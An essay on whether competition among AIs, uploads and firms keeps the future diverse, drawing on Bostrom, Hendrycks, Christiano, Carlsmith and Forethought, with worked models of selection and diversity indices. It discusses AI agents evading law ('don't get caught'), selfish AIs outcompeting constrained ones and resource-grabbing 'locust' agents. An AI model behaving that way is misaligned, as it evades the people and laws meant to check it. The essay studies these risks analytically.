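# Does Competition Preserve Diversity or Favour a Few Efficient Replicators?

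## What is the claim that competition keeps the future diverse?

A multipolar future is a long-run future in which many independent agents or powers compete and none can overrule the rest. Its opposite is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether advanced technology will lead to a multipolar future or a singleton, and how each would affect the variety of minds, cultures and organisations.

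Some people find a multipolar world reassuring because they think it would keep the future diverse. A single ruling power could impose one way of life on everyone, with nobody outside it to object. If several powers hold one another in check, none of them can do this, so each group can keep living and building in its own way.

Others expect the reverse. If agents compete openly, those that copy themselves and gather resources fastest will make up a growing share of the total, while those that spend effort on anything else will dwindle. Eventually, even without a tyrant imposing uniformity, only a few types would remain, all of maximal fitness.

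The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its modern form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He asked whether unregulated evolution among artificial intelligences and uploads (human minds transferred to computers) might gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about. He did not predict that it would, but he challenged the belief that evolution tends towards the good. The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled a wasteful race to colonise space in 1998, and he later wrote *The Age of Em*, about an economy of copied minds. The blogger Scott Alexander brought the worry about ruinous competition to a much wider readership in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI researcher Beren Millidge each gave a talk on whether good or human values could survive among competing AIs, and Millidge followed his with an essay, *AI Monotheism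 vs AI Polytheism* (2026).

### One power or many

The half of the hopeful claim that concerns singletons is the weaker half. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a power that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. This definition doesn't require uniformity. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left its inhabitants alone. Bostrom even imagines such a machine using evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity inside its borders. A singleton with many cultures is therefore at least coherent.

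Bostrom grants that a bad singleton would face none of the outside correctives that exist today. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, rivals may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reform. The hope is therefore better stated as a claim about insurance, that a world of many powers keeps alternatives in existence in case one goes wrong. This protects against failure only if the alternatives differ, so the argument depends entirely on the other half of the claim, that many competing powers will stay different from one another.

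"Many" can also mean very different numbers. Millidge distinguishes an AI oligopoly, in which a few distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world with an enormous population of AIs. Game theory suits the oligopoly, where each player's individual moves matter, while the diluted world calls for the large-population tools of economics and evolutionary theory. Arguments from selection apply most directly to the diluted world. With only three great powers, selection has few competitors to act on, and luck or a well-timed alliance may matter more than a small difference in growth rate.

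### How selection works

Selection is the process by which heritable variants that reproduce or grow faster come to make up more of a population. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble the ones they derive from, and different variants reproduce at different rates.

One version of a program can displace another without attacking it, even if it copies itself only slightly faster. Suppose a server has room for 1,000 copies and starts with 500 each of a fast version and a slow one. Every hour, each fast copy leaves 2 copies and each slow copy leaves 1.8 on average, and the operator then deletes copies at random until 1,000 remain. The ratio of fast to slow copies grows by a factor of 2/1.8, or about 1.11, each hour. After ten hours the fast version holds 74% of the server on average. After fifty hours about five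 slow copies remain, and after a hundred the slow version has almost certainly gone.

The trend disappears if any one of the conditions is missing. If all the copies are alike, there are no differences for selection to act on. If each new copy's speed is random, whatever its parent's speed, fast copies leave more offspring, but those offspring are no faster than the rest. If both versions leave the same number of copies, their shares change only by chance.

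The geneticist George Price put the general case into an equation. Write *z* for any trait, *w* for the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar for the average over the population. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how far copies differ from their originals. Suppose the trait on the server is the copying rate itself and copying is exact, so that the second term is zero. The covariance is then the variance of the copying rate, which starts at 0.01, and the average rate rises from 1.9 to about 1.905 in the first hour. As the slow version becomes rare, the variance shrinks towards zero, and so does the hourly gain in the average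 rate. In this simple setting, selection uses up the variety that drives it, as the pessimists argue.

### Why the conditions could hold outside biology

Price's equation has no term for genes. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, builds on this to argue that selection can act on ideas, products and AI systems, and that the second condition requires only that each version resemble the last. Exact copying helps but is not necessary. A firm rarely produces offspring, but it keeps its routines from year to year, rivals imitate the profitable ones, and profitable firms expand while others close. Firms therefore meet all three conditions, though they meet the second only loosely because managers can rewrite a routine quickly.

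Programs meet the conditions for natural selection more closely. Hendrycks's example is the web browser. Developers released many versions, each version inherited most of its code from the last, and users abandoned the ones that worked badly. AI models fit the same description. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on evolution in AI, compares modified models or agents to offspring, and developers' testing of candidate models and keeping the best to differential reproduction. Later models can also inherit learned improvements, a form of inheritance of acquired characteristics that biological evolution mostly lacks. Researchers can also run the process on instructions alone. For *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), they evolved the prompts of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

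A digital mind would meet the conditions most strictly. Bostrom points out that an upload's copy would be identical to the original and would need no time to grow up, so an upload population might double in days or less. Such a mind would be a replicator in the full sense, meaning something that passes its features to its copies, as a gene or a self-copying molecule does.

Researchers dispute whether today's AI systems already evolve in a worrying sense. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in 2026 that replication, heredity, variation and selection now exist in digital systems. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) responds to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific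 certainty should not delay measures against serious harm. This principle supports acting early, but it isn't evidence about how close the danger is.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) single out a distinction between "breeder" settings, where humans control the process, and open "ecosystem" settings. A dog breeder can maintain a hundred breeds for as long as buyers want them. In an open ecosystem, nobody decides what to keep, so variety persists only if the competition itself allows it. Rana and Singh add that regulators still lack a reproducible way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

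### Fitness, niches and the advantage of being rare

The pessimists' argument depends on fitness, which is the expected rate at which a type reproduces or grows in a given environment. Hendrycks uses the word more loosely, for the degree to which an AI system propagates. This looser usage risks making "the fittest will spread" true by definition, because the fittest type is whichever one spread. The first definition is less prone to this problem, since an expected rate can differ from what actually happens.

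Fitness depends as much on the environment as on the type. The environment includes the other competitors and the rules, and Bostrom observes that the way a society is set up partly determines which types are fit. If the server's operator charged for every copy made, the slow version might well be the fitter one. The traits that make a type maximally fit therefore depend on the conditions, and a world with varied conditions could have many maximally fit types.

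A niche is the set of conditions and resources in which a type can maintain itself. Suppose some of the server's processors are of an old design that only the slow version can use. The fast version takes the new processors, the slow version keeps the old ones, and both last indefinitely. In the original example, the two versions competed for the same thousand places and nothing else distinguished them, so only one survived. This is competitive exclusion, the elimination of all but one of several types that depend on the same limiting factor in the same way.

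Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is, can also preserve diversity, even without separate resources. Suppose the operator installs a scanner that learns to recognise the fast version from the copies it meets, and so deletes a larger share of them the more common they are. The fast version's hourly rate falls in a straight line from 2 copies when it is very rare to 1.6 when it fills the server, while the slow version's stays at 1.8. The two rates are equal when each version holds half the places, so the fast version loses ground above half and gains below it. Each version therefore increases again after becoming rare, which ecologists call stable coexistence.

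Frequency dependence can also favour common types. Bostrom imagines uploads trading mental modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, and notes that uploads built to a common standard would cooperate better and so be more productive. Each new adopter would then make the standard more attractive to the next. With such increasing returns, a type can win because it is already common, even if a rival would have done better from an equal start.

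All these servers satisfy Lewontin's conditions. One ends up with a single version, two keep both, and a server with increasing returns could end up with only the worse version. So knowing that selection operates on AIs, firms or uploads isn't enough to determine whether competition will preserve diversity or favour a few replicators. That depends on whether rare types gain or lose share, which has to be established with evidence about the particular kind of competition.

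### Two meanings of convergence

Much of the argument about a uniform future confuses takeover with convergent evolution, because the word "convergence" fits both. In a takeover, one type replaces the others, as the fast program did on the server. In convergent evolution, lineages independently acquire similar traits, and none has to disappear. In the standard example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and both groups still exist.

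After a takeover, everything the winner carried becomes universal, including hidden flaws and features that did nothing to help it win. After convergent evolution, lineages resemble each other only where the same pressure acted on them. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, for example, and only the human eye has a blind spot. Evidence for one process is therefore poor evidence for the other. The repeated evolution of eyes suggests that selection often finds the same solution to the same problem, but it is no reason to expect a single surviving species.

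Hendrycks mostly predicts convergence. He expects many AIs, and gives reasons why variety should be an advantage: specialists outperform generalists in a team, groups of differing systems make better decisions, and a mixed population is harder to wipe out with one shock. But he thinks these AIs will share selfishness, in the sense of behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense. They would differ in skills and design but be alike in the trait he fears most, so optimism about variety and pessimism about selfishness could both be justified.

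Bostrom's 2004 scenarios are takeovers, in which a type either loses its resources and dies out or survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the total shrinks towards nothing. For example, suppose two populations start at equal size and grow by 1% and 2% a year. After a thousand years, the slower one is about 21,000 times its original size but makes up only about one part in 19,000 of the whole. Diversity measured by the number of surviving types would be unchanged.

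Some cases fall between takeover and convergence. In 2022 Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favour of Edge, which uses the same browser engine as Google's Chrome. The companies remained rivals and the products kept separate names, but one engine had spread to both. Millidge's essay suggests that AIs able to exchange weights or other internal information could become alike in a similar way, much as bacteria pass genes directly between lineages. In these cases a component takes over while the lineages that carry it survive, so whether one type has won depends on whether one is counting companies, browsers or engines.

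Convergence could even end the multipolar world. In his note on singletons, Bostrom allows that a singleton might form without conquest if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. He would count those cultures as a single agency, however many governments they kept.

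## What kinds of diversity are there, and which one is meant?

A world of two hundred governments that all hold the same values would be diverse by one measure and uniform by another. "Diversity" can mean at least five different things in this debate, and people who disagree about whether competition preserves it are sometimes counting different ones:

- lineages, or lines of descent that go back to separate origins
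- designs or strategies, or ways of being built and of competing, whatever their ancestry
- value systems, or what agents ultimately want
- holders of power, or people and organisations that control resources in their own right
- ways of life, or what agents spend their time doing and experiencing

### How the five come apart

Suppose a million people each own a copy of the same digital mind, and secure property rights stop them from taking each other's copies. Power is then divided among a million people, but the copies share one lineage and one design. The owners may have different values and give their copies different work, but a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

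Something similar already exists on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models that anyone can download and adapt. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected records of 2,556,240 models there and linked 685,139 of them in a family network. Only 61,386, about one in eleven, were base models, from which developers had derived the others. The largest connected family held 43.7% of the network and had several founders, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, because developers can merge models from different families.

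Downloads on the same site became less concentrated among developers. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated, but developers outside the top twenty raised their share from 20% to more than half. This count depends on whether one credits downloads of an adapted model to the adapter or to the developer of the base model, and Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid.

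Ancestry is also an imperfect guide to a model's design. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) treats each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and similar labels) as a rough genome. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models with the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child, which suggests that developers were changing the variants in the same direction. For example, variants tended to shift from supporting many languages to supporting only English. These labels record how developers describe their models, so models with matching labels may still behave differently.

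Many designs can also exist without any real way of life. Bostrom imagines an advanced society full of intricate structures, some simpler than a human mind and some far more complex, in which nothing is conscious. It would be very diverse if measured by the number of architectures, but Bostrom calls it uninhabited.

Values and ways of life can each vary without the other. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes in *Convergence and Compromise* that people with very different worldviews widely agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, although it doubts that today's agreement is good evidence of moral convergence later. People who share those values can still live as monks, farmers or programmers.

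Conversely, rival moral theories can recommend the same life for everyone. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) derives this from two principles that nearly all theories of population ethics accept: an outcome is better if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, and only the levels of welfare matter, not who has them. Together they imply that a population of identical lives is better than a varied population of the same size if each identical life is even slightly better than the best of the varied lives. Average utilitarians, who want the highest average welfare, must accept this, and so must egalitarians, since identical lives are perfectly equal. If minds could be copied exactly, followers of both theories might fill their separate territories with copies of the same blissful life.

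Which kind matters depends on what one wants diversity for. Diversity of lineages and designs should matter to someone who fears a hidden flaw shared by every AI, and diversity among holders of power to someone who fears domination. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) discusses a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen defend diversity of values. They argue that a society whose members care intensely about different things can cure cancer, help the homeless and protest against unjust government all at once. Some members will also develop unusual moral visions, and a few of these may be real advances.

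### Variety, balance and disparity

Even once we have decided what to count, diversity depends on more than the number of types. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that fields from ecology to energy policy combine the same three properties when they discuss diversity. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the total is divided among them, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. Each property is necessary for diversity but insufficient on its own.

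His examples show that a single property can mislead. Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an even mix of three more similar sources. Disparity also affects the other two properties, because counting types or measuring their shares requires first deciding which differences make two things separate types. "Renewable energy" is one type or half a dozen, depending on whether wind, solar and tidal power seem different enough to list separately.

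Variety and balance can be combined in a single figure, the effective number of types. This is the number of equally common types that would be as diverse as the actual, uneven population. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that ecologists should use it instead of raw indices such as Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about the species of a randomly chosen individual. A community of sixteen equally common species is intuitively twice as diverse as one of eight, but their entropies, in bits, are 4 and 3. The effective numbers are 16 and 8. If type *i* has share $p_i$ of the population and there are *S* types, the general formula is

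$${}^{q}D = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

These figures are also called Hill numbers. The order *q* sets how much rare types count. At order 0 every type counts equally, so the result is the number of types. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$, which weights each type exactly by its share. At order 2 it becomes $1/\sum p_i^2$, which gives extra weight to common types.

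Suppose one type holds 90% of a population and a hundred others hold 0.1% each. At order 0 there are 101 effective types. At order 1, the dominant type adds 0.095 to the sum in the exponent and the rare types together add 0.691, which gives exp(0.786), or about 2.2 effective types. At order 2, the dominant type's squared share is 0.81 and the others' squared shares total 0.0001, which gives 1/0.8101, or about 1.2 effective types.

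| Population | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 types with equal shares | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| One type with 90%, a hundred with 0.1% each | 101 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| One type with 90%, one with 10% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The order-2 effective number is almost the same whether the last tenth belongs to one type or to a hundred. It is the reciprocal of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which economists use to measure market concentration and Longpre and colleagues apply to AI models.

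Wei and colleagues found 29,362 separate families in their Hugging Face network, so diversity is high at order 0. At order 2 there are at most about 5.2 effective families, because the largest family has 43.7% of the models and that share alone contributes 0.19 to the sum of squares. The order 2 figure weights families by the number of models in them, and weighting by use could give a different answer.

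The formula still ignores disparity, because it treats any two types as completely different. Ecologists have extended it to discount similar types. At order 2, the extended version multiplies together the shares of each pair of types and their similarity, from 0 for wholly different to 1 for identical, then adds up the products and takes the reciprocal. A hundred equally common variants of one AI model, each 95% similar to every other, amount to only about 1.05 effective types. But the 95% figure depends on a judgement about which differences matter, and Stirling doubts that any single index could combine all three properties in a uniquely reliable way.

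### Two ways of being outcompeted

In Bostrom's scenarios, the losing type either goes extinct or has an ever smaller share, and these outcomes correspond to different orders of diversity. Extinction lowers the number of types, which is diversity of order 0. A shrinking share does not change that number, but the effective number of types at orders 1 and 2 eventually falls towards one.

He worries for eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, even when these reduce their fitness. He doubts that they could hold off fitness-maximising competitors forever. Even if they could, he argues, the result would be a disaster, because the competitors would have used up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Secure property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but not unclaimed territory.

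Bostrom's argument concerns lost resources, and a group can gain resources while its share falls. He accepts that agents without any inner life, such as robots that own property, could benefit eudaemonic agents if they increased total resources enough. If a group's share falls from half to a tenth while the total grows a hundredfold, the group ends up with twenty times as much as before. Effective numbers reflect only the fall in share. Someone who wants as much worthwhile life as possible should also look at absolute quantities, while someone who worries about being outvoted or outgunned has more reason to look at shares.

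### How many holders of power would be best?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses several simple models to estimate how many people should share power after a period of explosive AI progress, judged only by how good the resulting future would be. Its estimate is about 10,000 to a million people, assuming they differ from each other about as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

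In one, an auction sells off the resources of space. Most powerholders are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about distant galaxies. A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, and a few are "rivals", whose plans for the same resources are incompatible with this. The distant galaxies go cheaply to whichever of these two groups is present, so the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' fraction of the two groups combined. If bodhisattvas make up a proportion *p* of people and rivals a proportion *q*, the expected value with *N* powerholders is

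$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 9% of the maximum with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and almost 50% with 100,000. Beyond that, more powerholders add almost nothing. Forethought thinks that bodhisattvas could be as common as 1 in 4 or as rare as 1 in a million, and if rivals are similarly common, it expects the gains to level off between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

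Another model concerns moral public goods, which are outcomes that everyone values a little. Suppose each powerholder values a unit of spending on such a good a thousandth as much as a unit spent on a private project. No one would pay for the good alone, but if a thousand powerholders agree to contribute a unit each, they break even, and if more than a thousand do, they all gain. Forethought guesses that these valuations range from equal to that of the private project down to a millionth of it, so the benefit of adding powerholders again runs out at around a million. This kind of moral trade needs a government or a deal that can bind very large numbers of people.

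The gains from better reflection come with fewer powerholders. A lone dictator may have only flatterers around them, and Forethought expects the first ten to a hundred powerholders to bring most of the benefit of hearing disagreement from equals. Up to about 10,000, adding powerholders also makes it more likely that someone will develop a rare value system containing an insight the others missed. But each additional powerholder might be a "destroyer", someone willing and able to wreck the whole future alone. Adding destroyers to the bodhisattva model puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000, although Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage.

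These numbers depend heavily on guessed rates, and Forethought's own best guess is that the true optimum is higher than the optimum in its models. In Stirling's terms, the estimate concerns only variety and takes disparity as given. The bodhisattva model also assumes that bodhisattvas and rivals have equal resources on average. Forethought acknowledges that disparity is the weak point, since people who seize power together would probably be much more alike than two strangers. The problem could be far worse with digital minds. If a million powerholders were copies of one mind with the same values, the chance of finding a bodhisattva among them would be no better than with a single powerholder.

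### What multipolarity guarantees

Forethought's powerholders also differ from the independent powers of a multipolar world. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but billions of voters might share power in it. Three rival dictatorships would make a multipolar world with only three powerholders.

A singleton must lack only a second independent power at the highest level, so it can still have many lineages, designs, values and ways of life. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many independent agents pursuing their own goals. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a range of different societies as a safeguard against its own failures. It could also permit experiments, because it could still intervene if one became dangerous. He separately claims that only a singleton could keep evolution from going badly wrong.

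Multipolarity guarantees that second power by definition. It also limits imbalance somewhat, since no power can be strong enough to overrule the rest, but one of them could still hold most of the world's wealth if the others had weapons that deterred it. It implies nothing about disparity, since rival powers could all run the same AI model and copy whichever strategy worked best.

Bostrom's definition seems to require some difference of goals in a multipolar world, since universal agreement on values would make a singleton. But that difference could be very small. If a million copies of one mind each wanted resources for itself, their goals would conflict and the world would stay multipolar, although every copy had the same character. Different ways of life require more, because a power must want to live differently and be able to keep doing so while its rivals do whatever makes them grow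 fastest.

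## Does competition remove every value except growth?

In a scenario that Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", agents that spend time on love, jokes, games or philosophy slowly give way to agents that don't, even though nobody forbids these activities. People enjoy them because doing so was adaptive for their ancestors, and Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will stay adaptive. In an economy of copyable minds, the fittest way to live might be constant, repetitive work that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers could be conscious and still lack most of what makes life worth living.

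Present prosperity is weak evidence that values other than growth can survive competition, because humans are far from an evolutionary equilibrium. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to a sperm or egg bank at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. People choose small families and children take years to grow up, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Their numbers might therefore outrun economic growth until the average income barely covered the cost of running a copy, leaving nothing to spend on activities such as dancing.

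Alexander finds a similar pattern in ordinary human competition. In what he calls a multipolar trap, rivals compete for some goal, and one finds it can do better by sacrificing something they all value. The others must make the same sacrifice or fall behind. Once they all have, nobody is ahead, and the thing they sacrificed is gone. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of notes on his essay, lists arms races, educational credentials and politicians' campaign tactics among the examples.

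Hendrycks applies the idea to the rules that companies give their AI agents. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may break the law only rarely, but it does better on those occasions, so the company that uses it expands and competitors copy the design. Hendrycks compares this process, which requires no malice, to selection among lions. Male lions often kill other males' cubs because the mother will then mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

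### The argument step by step

Together, the three authors' points make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents differ in what they value, and their successors mostly inherit those values.
2. Some values are costly. Agents that hold them spend resources on things that bring in no further resources, or refuse actions that would pay.
3. Agents that bear these costs grow more slowly than similar agents that do not.
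4. No law, agreement or compensating advantage closes the gap, and competition lasts long enough for the gap to matter.
5. Therefore the share of resources held by agents with costly values shrinks towards zero, and agents that value only growth, or behave as if they did, end up with nearly everything.

Even a small cost is enough, given time. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and each earns 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its return on whatever it enjoys, so its wealth grows by 9% a year. After *t* years, the saver is richer by a factor of

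$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.09}\right)^{t}$$

This comes to 1.6 after fifty years, 2.5 after a hundred and about 96 after five hundred. By then the spender's share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 1%, although its own wealth is about five billion billion times larger than at the start and it has spent some on enjoyment every year.

No finite economy could grow that much, so in practice growth would stop earlier and the spender would lose less. How long growth lasts matters as much as the size of the cost. The gap also depends on the assumption that the enjoyment doesn't raise the spender's return. If rest and play raised that return from 10% to a little over 11.1%, the spender could keep up by reinvesting nine-tenths of it.

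Bostrom considers whether enjoyable but apparently useless behaviour could be an advantage as a signal. A peacock's tail is hard to fake because only a fit bird can grow and carry one, and art or parties might similarly advertise the abilities of advanced minds. He has three doubts. First, many displays in nature evolved through sexual selection, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make displays unnecessary, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. Third, many costly signals are not worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

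### Saving now and spending later

An agent with costly values could also avoid falling behind by postponing its spending. It could save everything for 500 years, matching the other agent's fortune, and only then begin to enjoy it. Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, considered this kind of imitation in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose AIs with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans form 99 equal groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should expect to finish with about 1% of the total, leaving human values with about 99%.

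This works only if, for any strategy the AIs could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group with similar resources has a comparable strategy that wins about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that the group can later use for any purpose. This condition is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument in game theory. In games such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a guaranteed way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

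Where the assumption holds, even values that take resources to satisfy don't slow anyone's growth during the competition. Selection is then neutral between values, and on average the starting mix persists. Competitors would still come to use similar methods. A utilitarian and a machine that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would build the same factories and defences, and their aims would become visible only when they used the resources they had gathered. Several value systems could survive in this way, even if everyone worked in the same way for centuries.

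Imitation also requires patience. At a return of 10%, each year of waiting allows 10% more enjoyment, so an agent that cares equally about every year has no reason to stop saving until growth slows. An agent that cares mainly about the present starts spending at once and falls behind. Christiano accepts that AIs that care more about the distant future might gain a one-time advantage over humans, but he expects the two to compete evenly after that.

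Wei Dai, commenting below the post, thought humanity could still lose much of the future's potential value through a one-time advantage, because people might decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term. He also doubted that people could steal strategies too subtle for them to understand. An AI that respected its user's mistaken judgements would compete badly, while one that overrode them would reduce the user's control. Christiano replied that the user could give a general instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in charge of it, and the AI could work out how.

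### Which investors survive in a market

*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, models investors with different beliefs and preferences who trade indefinitely. They all save the same fraction of their wealth but spread it differently across assets. Wealth grows fastest for an investor who bets in proportion to the true probabilities, as someone with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility would. An equally well-informed investor with a different attitude to risk can lose ground to this one, so rationality does not guarantee survival.

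The picture changes when investors also choose how much to save, as they do in Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Each investor *i* has a discount factor $\beta_i$, the weight it puts on next year's consumption relative to this year's. It also has beliefs about what will happen, and $I_i$ measures how far they are from the truth. In a complete market, where people can trade claims on every possible event, the investors who survive are those with the highest value of

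$$\ln \beta_i - I_i$$

The reason is that an efficient market leaves no trade that could help one investor without hurting another. For any two investors *i* and *j*, this requires

$$\lambda_i\,\beta_i^{\,t}\,p_i(t)\,u_i'(c_i) = \lambda_j\,\beta_j^{\,t}\,p_j(t)\,u_j'(c_j)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that reflects initial wealth, $p(t)$ is the probability the investor assigned in advance to the events of the first *t* years, and $u'(c)$ is the benefit of a little more consumption. If *j* is more patient than *i* and equally accurate, $\beta_j^{\,t}p_j(t)$ grows without limit relative to $\beta_i^{\,t}p_i(t)$. To keep the two sides equal, $u_i'(c_i)$ must grow without limit relative to $u_j'(c_j)$. Total consumption has a ceiling, so the benefit to *j* of extra consumption can't fall towards zero. The benefit to *i* must therefore grow without limit, which requires *i*'s consumption to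 shrink towards nothing.

Accuracy can make up for impatience. Suppose one toss of a fair coin matters each year, and an investor with a discount factor of 0.97 thinks heads has a 60% chance. This mistake hurts its survival about as much as lowering its discount factor to 0.95 would. An accurate investor with a discount factor of 0.96 would therefore outlast the first investor despite being less patient.

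The survival formula does not include risk attitudes or tastes. An investor who wants to spend its money on opera has the same prospects as one who wants paperclips, if they are equally patient and accurate. The formula therefore agrees with the strategy-stealing assumption about most values. It also agrees with Bostrom's pessimism about agents that insist on enjoying themselves now, because patience affects survival.

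The result assumes that markets are complete, everyone honours contracts, and total resources stay between fixed limits. It also assumes that investors never die or copy themselves and cannot rob one another. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, attitudes to risk and saving can affect survival, and investors with accurate beliefs can vanish while mistaken ones thrive. For example, a mistaken belief may lead an investor to save more than a well-informed one would. In an economy of minds that could copy themselves without a contract or a parent's income, the formula would at best describe one of several pressures.

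### Values that rivals cannot imitate

In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on Forethought's podcast ForeCast, Carlsmith argues that some values give their holders an advantage that agents with other values can't copy without loss. He worries most about agents that value growth or the consumption of resources for its own sake, which he has called locusts. For example, a locust and a paperclip maximiser might each reach a new galaxy where burning the resources very wastefully would make the journey to the next one 1% faster. The locust would burn them willingly, but a paperclip maximiser that did the same would have nothing left to make paperclips from.

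On a single route, a civilisation travelling 1% faster than a rival makes up a million-year head start in a hundred million years. But the danger depends on physics. If every expanding civilisation soon approached the speed of light, or if a galaxy were far easier to defend than to capture, there would be little to gain from burning one. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space, but he does not share their confidence.

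Such agents could be highly intelligent. Insects that strip a field and cancers that kill their host compete poorly in the long run. An effective locust would need excellent spaceships, a deep understanding of the universe and the ability to solve new problems, so Carlsmith expects superintelligent minds, possibly conscious ones. A locust world might also be varied, with agents constantly changing their strategies in response to one another. He finds limited comfort in this, since the agents might differ in how they work while all wanting the same thing. He has become uneasy about the word "locust" because it makes a spectrum of agents sound like a single enemy, when some of them might be willing to bargain.

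Moral constraints can also put agents at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie or steal may understand how a dishonest rival wins but still won't copy it. Hendrycks's law-abiding AI is in this position. The most competitive methods might also cause harm directly. If the most efficient political system exploited its workers, agents that cared about those workers would have to either reject the system or cause the suffering they wanted to prevent.

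Agents may also have vulnerable dependants. In a war with engineered diseases, an AI that wanted to protect biological humans would have to spend resources on clean air and shelter for them, while a paperclip maximiser could ignore the diseases. Even if the two AIs were equally capable, the first would be at a disadvantage because of what it was protecting.

Agents that care less about value drift, the gradual change of values over time or between generations, may also have an advantage. An agent that wants its successors to share its exact values has to check each of them, and may hesitate to send copies where it can't supervise them. An agent that doesn't mind what its descendants want saves that effort. This helps spread its lineage and its tolerance of change, but does little to spread its other original values, since its descendants may soon want something else.

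Carlsmith also mentions agents that fail to reflect. An agent might adopt a profitable but cruel strategy that it would reject if it stopped to think, while a more careful rival held back. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct this, even if there are moral truths for intelligent beings to discover. In the interview, Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes a mind more powerful. Selection for general ability would push minds towards the right answers, but strong enough selection for power could produce minds with a blind spot there, and the same might be true of morality.

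### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith distinguishes these failures from negative-sum races, which leave every participant worse off than some available alternative. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and civilisations that waste resources to colonise space first would all prefer to go more slowly. Everyone in such a race has a reason to sign a binding agreement, whereas a locust does not, because it gets what it wants from the race. Better ways of making and checking commitments could help participants in negative-sum races reach such agreements.

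Alexander's traps mostly fit the first description, since every rival gives something up and none ends up ahead. Carlsmith thinks the essay doesn't separate the two problems clearly enough. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. This may well be right about arms races, where a little goodwill could help both sides reach an agreement that is already in their interest. It is a weaker reply to Hendrycks, because if the 5% of unselfishness puts people at any disadvantage, selection could gradually remove it.

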